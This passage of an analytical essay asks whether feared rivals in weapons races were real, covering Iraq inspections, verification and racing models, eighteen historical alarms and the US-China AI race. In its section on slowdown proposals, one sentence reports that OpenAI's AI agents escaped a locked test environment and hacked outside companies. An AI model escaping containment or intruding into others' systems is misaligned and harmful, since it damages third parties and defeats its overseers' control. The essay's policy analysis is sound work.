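In Iraq the question was whether to start a war rather than whether to build a weapon, but the reasoning about evidence was much the same. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 after four years away. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew somewhat further than the UN allowed, and they had started destroying the missiles when the war began. They found no active programme to make nuclear, chemical or germ weapons. In early March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, asked for several more months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

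The inspectors were right, but many officials had a reason to discount them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a nuclear programme much larger than Western intelligence had suspected, and Iraq hid its germ-weapons programme until 1995. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official in 2002 was 90 percent sure Iraq had weapons and thought inspectors would miss them half the time. A search that found nothing would lower his estimate only to about 82 percent.

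More months of searching without finding weapons would have further lowered the estimated likelihood that Iraq had them, which is the best argument for the longer inspections Blix wanted. But it would not have persuaded officials who wanted to remove Saddam Hussein in any case, or those who took each failure to find weapons as proof of how well Iraq hid them.

Iraq could have done far more to reassure the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow the government, rather than because it had weapons to hide. This explanation fits the later years well but is less convincing for the early 1990s, when Iraq did have a germ-weapons programme to hide.

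### When looking is itself a threat

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as one example of a general problem. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons also learns how strong its defences are and how best to attack it. If one state needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, no deal is possible.

In their basic model, one state may try to arm and another watches it. Trying costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. Avoiding an arms race or a war saves the two states a total of *S*, which the watcher can use to reward the other for not arming. Let *G* be what a state gains from getting the weapon compared with being caught, and let *δ*, a number slightly below 1, discount the future. A deal without inspectors can then hold if

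*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what he can expect to gain. For example, let *λ* be 0.1, *S* 10, *G* 40 and *k* 1, and ignore discounting. The watcher then needs at least a 22 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If satellites and spies cannot provide that, the two states need inspectors. Inspectors raise *τ*, but what they learn may also improve the watcher's chances in a war. A watcher who expects to win easily may prefer attacking to providing the reward.

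The paper finds the same trade-off between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure about Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the construction of large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, as SALT I did. Inspectors of AI computing centres could face the same problem.

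A refusal to admit inspectors is hard to interpret, because the government may be hiding either a weapon or a weakness. Khrushchev had good reason to keep inspectors away from his missile bases in 1960, since they would have found almost no missiles there. Agreeing to intrusive checks is more informative, because a government that meant to build the weapon regardless would usually have more to lose by agreeing.

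### Can knowing more make a race worse?

Suppose that the checks work and everyone knows exactly how far everyone else has got. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which this often makes a race more dangerous. They designed it for AI but meant it to apply to other technology races too. Its assumptions are:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
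- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
- A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score always wins.
- The winner's project ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

When *μ* is high, capability mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

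| Enmity *e* | *μ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so it is reckless when the other team is close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team guesses that it is probably ahead and can be careful. The winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak, which at high *μ* is less likely than the two being close together. The fourth row is an exception, since openness is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a great deal.

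Real research also involves luck, and the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore replaced the certain winner with a probability. If *k* is a team's capability minus its safety, team 1 wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not enmity. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a team a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, about 65 percent when it is 6, and 99 percent when it is 50.

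They found that openness leads teams to relax when they discover they are far apart and to cut corners when they discover they are close. The second effect is stronger only when small leads decide the race. In the example they plot, with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than each side knowing only its own strength until *m* rises above about 6, after which it is more dangerous.

They illustrate this with past races. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles in the hope that the Americans would give up, but the Americans could not check his claims and built their own. Sputnik, which everyone could see, revealed a close race and made the Americans hurry. South Africa assembled nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond. These examples are suggestive, but they don't test the idea, because the authors chose examples that fit it. Also, the danger in the model is skimping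 on safety, which is not quite the same as deploying a thousand missiles.

Argentina and Brazil fit the models less neatly. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention them as countries that did not race because they knew they were far behind the nuclear powers. But neither was far ahead of the other, and openness eased the tension between them. This can still be consistent with the models if enmity was low or if a small lead would have made little difference.

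Both models assume that everyone is already racing and can choose only how careful to be. Nobody in them can discover that the rival does not exist or offer to stop. Those possibilities mattered most in the cases of the German bomb and the supposed American germ weapons, so the models are a poor argument against checking whether there is a race at all. They better support being careful about what to reveal once two close rivals are racing.

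### The cases compared

| Case | Was checking possible? | Would people have believed the result? | Would it have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | only by spying, until Alsos | Groves did not fully believe the British | for some scientists; probably not for the government by 1944 |
| Missile gap | yes, by satellite from 1960 | mostly, though the Air Force held out | it probably reduced the build-up |
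| Hydrogen bomb | tests yes, laboratory work no | yes, for a test | possibly, if both sides had accepted a ban |
| Multiple warheads | yes, before the first flight tests | probably | possibly, before August 1968 |
| American germ weapons, seen from Moscow | yes, at known sites | by Alibek, but not by the officers with him | probably not |
| Soviet germ weapons, seen from Washington | only with free access to the factories | yes | more spending on defences, and earlier pressure on Moscow |
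| Soviet beam weapons | yes, at one site | by most people | little, because it came so late |
| Argentina and Brazil | yes | yes | it helped to preserve a decision already made |
| Iraq | yes, with enough time | not by the American government | no |

Verification that Germany was not close to a bomb would have mattered differently to the scientists and the government. Albert Einstein said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues). Rotblat acted on much the same reasoning. But no country at war admits its enemy's inspectors, and by 1944 the government had other reasons to continue.

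Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge would have included a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. Such a ban would have been one of the few arrangements that needed no inspectors on the ground, because no country could have relied on so complicated a weapon without testing it. A ban on missiles with multiple warheads could have been verified in a similar way until the first flight tests. After those, inspectors would have had to open finished missiles to count the warheads.

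## How often the rival was real

Any count of how often the feared rival was real should include three more alarms.

### German battleships, 1909

In early 1909 the British Admiralty learned that Germany had secretly ordered some of its newest battleships ahead of the published timetable. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts, the latest and most heavily armed type of warship, by the spring of 1912. Now it thought 17 likely and 21 possible, when Britain would have 18. The public demanded eight new ships that year, up from the two the government had ordered the year before. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, according to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*.

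David Lloyd George, the chancellor, dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", but they had some basis. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted in March 1909 that two shipyards had been promised contracts several months early. He said he had only wanted a better price, and neither ship entered service ahead of time. The Admiralty knew that German shipyards and gun factories were excellent, and its head of intelligence thought they could finish a battleship in little more than two years. They took 36 to 40 months, partly because the only large supplier of armour usually delivered late. American analysts made a similar mistake half a century later, when they estimated the number of Soviet missiles from what the factories could produce.

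The government had taken the power to build four of the eight ships only because Germany might have 17. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, publicly revised his forecast at the end of March, but in July the government decided to build those four anyway. Hansard (1911), the record of Parliament, shows that a member asked McKenna why and that he replied that the answer was too long for question time.

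### A nuclear-powered bomber, 1958

On 1 December 1958 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber near Moscow. Such an aircraft could in theory stay in the air for a week or more. President Eisenhower said there was "absolutely no intelligence" to support the story. The magazine's retrospective, *1958*, calls the story an "elaborate hoax" that helped extend American funding for a few more years.

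The aircraft in the story existed, but it had ordinary engines and did not fly until October 1959. *Swallow and Caspian Sea* (Garthoff, 2016) explains that there was also a real Soviet research programme. Soviet designers had studied the idea since 1952, but made it a priority only after their intelligence service learned of an American test flight in December 1955. The American bomber had ordinary engines and carried a reactor to test the crew's shielding. A Soviet bomber made similar flights in the summer of 1961. Both governments gave up that year because the radiation was hard to block and long-range missiles could do the same job.

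The US Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered aircraft, and its intelligence chiefs predicted faster Soviet progress than the other agencies did in eight of the eleven relevant estimates. Garthoff finds that American estimates of the Soviet programme followed Americans' doubts about their own programme more closely than they followed news from the Soviet Union. In November 1961, after both programmes had ended, two Soviet military leaders proposed spreading a rumour that a nuclear-powered bomber had flown successfully. Nobody seems to have acted on it.

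### Kennedy's warning, 1963

President Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. China became the fifth in 1964. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, had almost certainly built some by 1970, and India tested a device in 1974 that it described as peaceful. The total was therefore between five and seven in 1975, depending on whether one counts Israel and India, and it is nine now.

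People who quote Kennedy's warning as a failed forecast often omit the words "unless we are successful". He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban in August 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Kennedy thought that what other countries built would depend on what the existing nuclear powers agreed, which is close to the opposite of the inevitability premise. Nobody knows how many nuclear states there would have been without the treaties.

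### Eighteen cases

In the table, "partly" under existence means the rival had only research, or a much smaller programme than people feared. Independence refers to the feared build-up, so the answer is "no" if the rival never attempted it, even while its opponents were arming. This assumes the rival would not have taken advantage of a pause, as Wohlstetter thought the Soviets might.

| Case | Who cited the rival | What they believed | What was true | Existence | Timing | Independence |
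|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German battleships, 1909 | British Admiralty | 17 to 21 by 1912 | 10; two orders placed early | partly | no | no |
| German atomic bomb, 1939–44 | Allied scientists and officials | a race for the bomb | a small research project | partly | no | no |
| German germ weapons, 1940–44 | British and American officials | an attack in preparation | almost entirely defensive research | no | no | no |
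| Japanese germ weapons, 1942 (disputed) | American officials | an enemy programme | a large programme, used in China | yes | yes | yes |
| Allied nerve agents, 1943 (disputed) | Otto Ambros | the Allies knew of tabun | they did not | no | unknown | no |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–49 (disputed) | Edward Teller, afterwards | the Soviets were catching up | a sprint from August 1945 | yes | yes | partly |
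| Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Teller and his allies | the Soviets would build it | theoretical work, no order to build | partly | partly | unknown |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1950 | US defence secretary | a Soviet threat | a programme since 1928 | yes | yes | yes |
| Soviet bombers, 1955–57 | US intelligence agencies | 700 by mid-1959 | 150 at most | partly | no | no |
| Soviet missiles, 1957–61 | US intelligence agencies | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 | partly | no | unknown |
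| Soviet nuclear-powered bomber, 1958 | *Aviation Week*, US Air Force | flying, or soon to fly | research only | partly | no | partly |
| Many nuclear states, 1963 (disputed) | President Kennedy | 15 or 20 by 1975 | 5 to 7 | partly | no | unknown |
| Soviet missile defence, 1960s | US defence officials | thousands of interceptors | 64 | partly | no | unknown |
| American germ weapons, 1970s | Soviet officials | a secret programme | closed, apart from a small CIA stock | no | no | no |
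| Soviet beam weapons, 1977–89 | US Air Force intelligence, Pentagon | lasers that could attack satellites | lasers far too weak | partly | no | unknown |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1980s | each about the other | a bomb programme | uranium enrichment, no bomb | partly | no | no |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002–03 (disputed) | US government | active programmes | none found | no | no | unknown |
| Foreign gain-of-function laboratories, 2011–17 (disputed) | flu researchers | others would do the work | several could | yes | yes | partly |

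Nature and terrorists are absent because neither could take part in a race in the usual sense, and mirror bacteria are absent because nobody is building them.

Of the 18 rivals, 4 pass the existence test, 10 partly pass and 4 fail. On timing, 4 pass, 1 partly passes, 12 fail and 1 is unknown. On independence, 2 pass, 3 partly pass, 7 fail and 6 are unknown. Only two rivals pass all three tests, and both were making germ weapons.

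### How the totals move

Several reasonable changes to the rules give very different answers on existence:

| Rule for existence | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Judge American germ weapons in 1967 and Iraq in 1990 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Ask whether the rival had the feared weapon, in roughly the feared quantity, within ten years | 8 | – | 10 |
| Count any research or small programme as a yes | 14 | – | 4 |
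| Count defensive research as well | 16 | – | 2 |
| Count only a programme on the feared scale | 4 | – | 14 |
| Drop the disputed cases | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The date matters because a belief about a rival's weapons can be true at one time and false later. Soviet officials who cited an American germ-weapons programme in 1967 were right, and so was anyone who suspected in 1990 that Iraq had one.

The people who raised the alarm look more accurate if we count weapons their rivals acquired within ten years of the warning. Germany passed 20 dreadnoughts after the First World War began, the Soviets had a hydrogen bomb by 1955 and over 700 missiles by late 1967, and the Allies acquired nerve agents after finding Germany's. But these later weapons are weak evidence that the rivals would have built them anyway, because several of them may have been responses to the other side's weapons.

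How often the rival was real depends most on what counts as a programme. The rival was real in 14 of 18 cases if any research counts, but in only 4 if the programme had to be on the feared scale. The loose definition is better for deciding whether to keep watching a rival, but the strict one is usually more useful for deciding whether to sprint, because a rival with a few laboratories may never produce a weapon.

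In the disputed cases, the people citing the rival were not clearly using it at the time as a reason to build a weapon. For example, American officials in 1942 mostly had Germany in mind rather than Japan, and Teller made his argument about the Soviet atomic bomb long afterwards. Without these six cases, the counts for timing are 1 yes, 1 partly and 10 no, and those for independence are 1 yes, 1 partly, 6 no and 4 unknown. These counts look damning for the racing argument, but excluding the six cases also removes three of the four fully real rivals, so a critic could fairly suspect that someone chose the rule to get this result.

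### The objections to Belfield's essay

Haydn Belfield had argued in an earlier essay that the sprints in the Manhattan Project and the missile gap were mistakes. One criticism was about the choice of cases. Belfield agreed that the essay would be clearly inadequate as evidence of an overall pattern. It did not define the full set of cases or show how typical these two were, it could be accused of picking them because the sprints were mistakes, and it relied mainly on two books.

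He replied that he had meant the essay as a caution. He wanted to give people, especially machine learning researchers who knew little history, two memorable stories that might prompt them to check whether they were really in a race. He thought it would be interesting to study whether mistaken sprints are more common than mistaken failures to sprint, but he had not tried to. This is a good defence of the essay, but it also means that nobody should cite it as evidence that rivals are *usually* imaginary.

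Another reader suspected hindsight bias and asked what would have happened if the fears had been correct. The reader argued that a government that is very unsure about an enemy should weigh the possible outcomes, which in 1942 included a Nazi monopoly on the bomb. Belfield replied that he had already called the early decisions defensible. He was struck that neither build-up stopped when accurate information came, in 1944 and 1961.

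The cases in the table fit that observation fairly well. Britain built its four extra battleships after McKenna had amended his forecast, and the United States kept adding warheads to its missiles after a treaty had limited Soviet missile defences. The nuclear-powered bomber is a counterexample, but it was much easier to cancel because it did not work.

Belfield's essay also mentioned underestimates, such as the American failure to expect a Soviet atomic bomb so soon. It gave the dreadnought programme of the early 1900s as a possible example of correct intelligence. Seligmann's research only partly supports this, because the Admiralty was right about the early orders but the forecast it considered most likely was 70 percent too high.

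### Which alarms people remember

False alarms make better stories than correct ones because they have a moment of discovery and often a repentant memoir. When an alarm is correct, few people ask who predicted the rival's weapon. Legislative and press investigations add to this imbalance because they expose intelligence failures rather than "the baseline of competence", as Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist who spent years in government archives, wrote in Good Authority.

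The distortion can be large. Suppose 70 of 100 alarms are correct, and historians cover eight in ten of the false ones but only one in ten of the correct ones. A reader will then find 24 false alarms and 7 correct ones, and conclude that about three-quarters of alarms are false, when the true figure is 30 percent.

The table omits Germany's tabun programme, which would have passed all three tests, because the Allies never claimed that Germany was building nerve agents. Heinrich Kliewe's warning about Allied and Soviet germ weapons was largely correct, but it is obscure because no race followed it.

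The 18 cases are not independent either. Nine come from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and three from the war between the Allies and Germany. US Air Force intelligence was among the most alarmed about bombers, missiles, the nuclear-powered bomber and beam weapons, so those four cases may partly reflect one office's habits. If each rivalry counts once, there are only eight observations. Even 18 independent cases drawn at random would leave the true rate uncertain, since four yeses out of 18 are compatible with a rate from about 9 to 45 percent.

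### Weapons that nobody built

The inevitability premise is most clearly false when everyone could have built a weapon and nobody did. These cases are hard to find because an abandoned idea leaves no factory or test, and often no written record. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites neutron bombs (which kill mainly by radiation), anti-satellite weapons that scatter debris, and certain bayonets as examples of states holding back without a formal agreement. The anti-satellite example is weak because China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites.

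AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to collect such cases more systematically. It looks for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but gave up because of harm to others or ethical concerns. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated, and none is a weapon:

- *Geoengineering*, meaning deliberate changes to the climate to offset global warming. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments.
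- *Nuclear power*, which some countries have banned or made very expensive through regulation.
- *Vaccine challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Ethics boards rarely allow them, and none took place for covid until several vaccines already had approval.

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons appear only among the plausible cases that the group has not studied.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the three. Scientists seem to have the most influence early, when a field is small and a few respected people can make a subject taboo. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Preventing people from using a technology also tends to slow its development, because they do not learn to make it cheaper or safer.

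AI Impacts' main doubt about the cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is whether anyone was really tempted. A faster covid vaccine, for example, would have been worth a great deal to the world but much less to the company that ran the trial. This limits the comparison with weapons, since a state that gets a weapon first expects to keep most of the advantage. The cases show that people sometimes leave a feasible technology alone for decades, but not how often, because the project finds its candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing.

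### Counting from the files

A better method is to check the estimates governments made at the time, whether or not they later became famous, against what happened. Wohlstetter did this for Soviet missiles and bombers and found mostly underestimates. Political scientists have since done it for the spread of nuclear weapons.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries intended to build the bomb. Close to 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy rose from very poor in the late 1950s, when the missile gap was also at its height, to very good in the 1960s. The study attributes this improvement to the agencies learning from their early failures.

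Bollfrass compared several countries' intelligence services and reached an even more favourable result. He calculated that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90 percent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable because the studies cover different periods and address somewhat different questions.

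Neither percentage measures how often an *alarm* is right, because most countries are not building a bomb, and an agency gets credit for every correct "no". If 5 out of 100 countries are building one, and an agency is right 90 percent of the time about both groups, it will correctly name four or five builders and wrongly name nine or ten other countries, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. That share would be much smaller among countries that already gave good grounds for suspicion.

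Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. Its finding closest to the racing argument is that the agencies did not habitually exaggerate "unless they anticipated arms race dynamics". Days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, for example, American analysts thought India could produce about a dozen bombs by 1970, but India had no such arsenal for another two decades. The agencies were generally more restrained about Argentina, which had no comparable nuclear rivalry, and they largely missed its secret enrichment plant.

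If this pattern is general, intelligence is least reliable when people argue that a rival will build the weapon anyway. But the comparison covers only two countries, and India was reacting to its rivals, so the analysts were right that there was a race but wrong about its speed.

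## Whether the record applies to the AI race

American officials and company leaders now make the same claim about China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in June 2026 that the "biggest risk" of AI was China surpassing the United States, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues for slower development but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

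"China will build it anyway" can mean that Chinese companies will make strong AI models, which they already do. It can also mean that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task), or that China would carry on if America slowed down. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing commonly assert that China would race regardless, and use this as a reason not to try diplomacy. The evidence they cite is often about Chinese companies.

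### What Chinese companies have built

In the first half of 2026, the top American companies seemed comfortably ahead. In July, a wave of Chinese models arrived that experts thought were rapidly closing the gap, according to The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*. So a rival exists, and for models like today's, the timing also fits the claim that rivals would build them anyway. Nobody can say whether the timing fits for superintelligence, because nobody knows how much computing power it would take.

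China is weakest in computing power. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies hold a substantial lead in it. Funding also looks unequal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. The comparison is rough because Alibaba, another Chinese developer, can pay for AI out of its other businesses.

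China's dependence on foreign chips makes it harder to treat its AI progress as independent of American decisions. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. If that is right, China's progress depends partly on American exports, even if China would not slow down in response to a slowdown by American AI companies. A government that slowed its own companies but kept exporting the best chips would get a very different result from one that also restricted exports.

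Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has loosened its export controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, prefers Chinese AI to run on American chips because controls give China a reason to make its own. One reply to *China won't win the AI race* adds that automated industry may matter more to the balance of power than superintelligence, and that China has a better chance there.

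### What the Chinese government wants

The best-known sceptic is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because it is inaccurate and believing it could make it true. His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

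Transformer's article gives much of the evidence. China's main national blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor superintelligence. Its drafters wanted to spread AI through industry to strengthen the economy and ease demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains only a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state-led sprint would require.

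Published plans are weak evidence by themselves. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against germ weapons while it was expanding its programme, and Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have. The scattering of computing power is better evidence, because a sprint would need a great deal of it in few hands. In 1944 Groves gave too little weight to the same kind of evidence, the absence of German factories.

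But a government that is not racing now may start later. A spectacular American success in AI might push Beijing to race, much as Hiroshima pushed Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb programme. Someone who favours racing can conclude that America should be far ahead by then, while a critic can answer that American racing would provoke China to start.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is also less reassuring about China's companies than about the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing artificial general intelligence. The United States got its lead without a state project, so China might not need one either. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously appear to be racing, but they cite an October 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

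### How the race story reached Washington

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer's article, which retells this episode from *The New Yorker*, gives later examples of appeals to competition with China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta warned senators in 2018 that regulation could leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing said it would let China take the lead. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for more data centres and looser copyright rules.

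Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) also found that the demand to beat China came largely from inside the industry. Like the US Air Force during the missile gap, the companies stand to gain from the alarm. The Air Force's officers were wrong, but an interested party can be right, and some company leaders plainly believe what they say. The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for two of the research groups that shaped American chip controls.

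A better reason for caution is that people have used the same rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Biden officials used the race to justify containment, and Trump officials have used it to justify deregulation. Since people can use the claim to justify almost any policy, its popularity in Washington is weak evidence that it is true.

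### The proposals to slow down

In 2026 several people building AI began asking for ways to slow down. Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause, and disclosed that its AI model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes both events.

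A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the following day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though not to begin one immediately, because each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). This is a weaker claim than the inevitability premise. The signatories think that rivals will continue if one company stops alone, but they would hardly ask for such tools if they thought rivals would continue regardless of any agreement.

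Amodei proposed a slowdown in September and set out principles for legislation in November. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can build its own successors, and broader rules on the pace of frontier AI development. The limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

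Sacks had answered the September proposal by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted product liability, rather than a government approval system, to discipline the companies. *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him on the fears: "I think this is becoming a panic." Axios reported in December that he had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

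Sacks has a point about sincerity, since Rotblat left Los Alamos without waiting for others to leave. But if one company left the race, the danger would remain if its competitors carried on, and liability works poorly when a disaster would cost more than any company could pay. A rule could result from regulatory capture and still make everyone safer.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics want more regulation but distrust the plan's author. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He also reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Their approval is some evidence that American rivals would accept a common limit, though they gave up nothing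 by expressing it.

### Would China slow down too?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion:

1. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other state, even one with nuclear weapons. It also assumes that governments understand this and care most about survival.
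2. A rival that sees America getting close then has a strong reason to attack its data centres or chip factories first. America avoids this danger only if the rival is unaware, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win.
3. A system able to defeat a superpower could also defeat its owner, if the owner lost control of it.
4. Even under control, it would give a few people enormous power over their own country.
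5. Informed governments should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and should race only if they expect others to.

These are the preferences of the Stag Hunt, in which the rival's choice depends on ours. The argument holds for leaders who accept the second and third steps. A leader who trusts the engineers to control the system, and doubts that anyone would dare to attack, may still prefer to build it no matter what the other side does. Even two governments with Stag Hunt preferences can race if each slightly fears the other.

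China's official response to Amodei's September essay is weak evidence of how it would treat an offer of equal restraint. Amodei had asked for safety coordination with China, but also for Washington to stop selling it powerful chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as a sign that America was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead. The Soviets rejected the American offer on multiple warheads in 1970 for much the same reason.

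There has been some cooperation. Alongside a state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But a hotline requires very little of either side. When the historian Niall Ferguson surveyed the subject that June, he saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI (Ferguson 2026).

| Claim about China | Existence | Timing | Independence |
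|---|---|---|---|
| Its companies will build models close to the best American ones | yes | yes, for models like today's | partly, because they need foreign chips |
| Its government is sprinting for superintelligence | no clear public evidence | unknown | unknown |

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most scholars who consider the point agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, because it can also show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons support the claim that rivals would build it anyway, while others weaken it.

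Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments ordered the atomic and hydrogen bombs. This weakens lessons drawn from a single decision, such as Speer's in 1942 or Stalin's in 1945. No such meeting in Beijing or Washington would reveal whether the work will continue. Evangelista's finding that Soviet weapons came from the top, often in response to foreign ones, may also be a bad guide to Chinese companies with customers and investors. The history of domestic pressure is more relevant here, because an American company's nearest rival is usually another American company.

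AI's civilian uses give countries more to lose from restraint. Nixon gave up germ weapons that his government hardly valued, and the scientists who stopped working towards mirror bacteria lost little. A country that stopped developing AI might lose medical research and much of its expected economic growth. Those two cases are weak precedents for a general halt, though they may fit a narrow ban on the most dangerous systems. Civilian use also makes the existence test too easy to pass, because every large economy has AI programmes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the interviewer doubted that anybody could be said to have won the electricity race.

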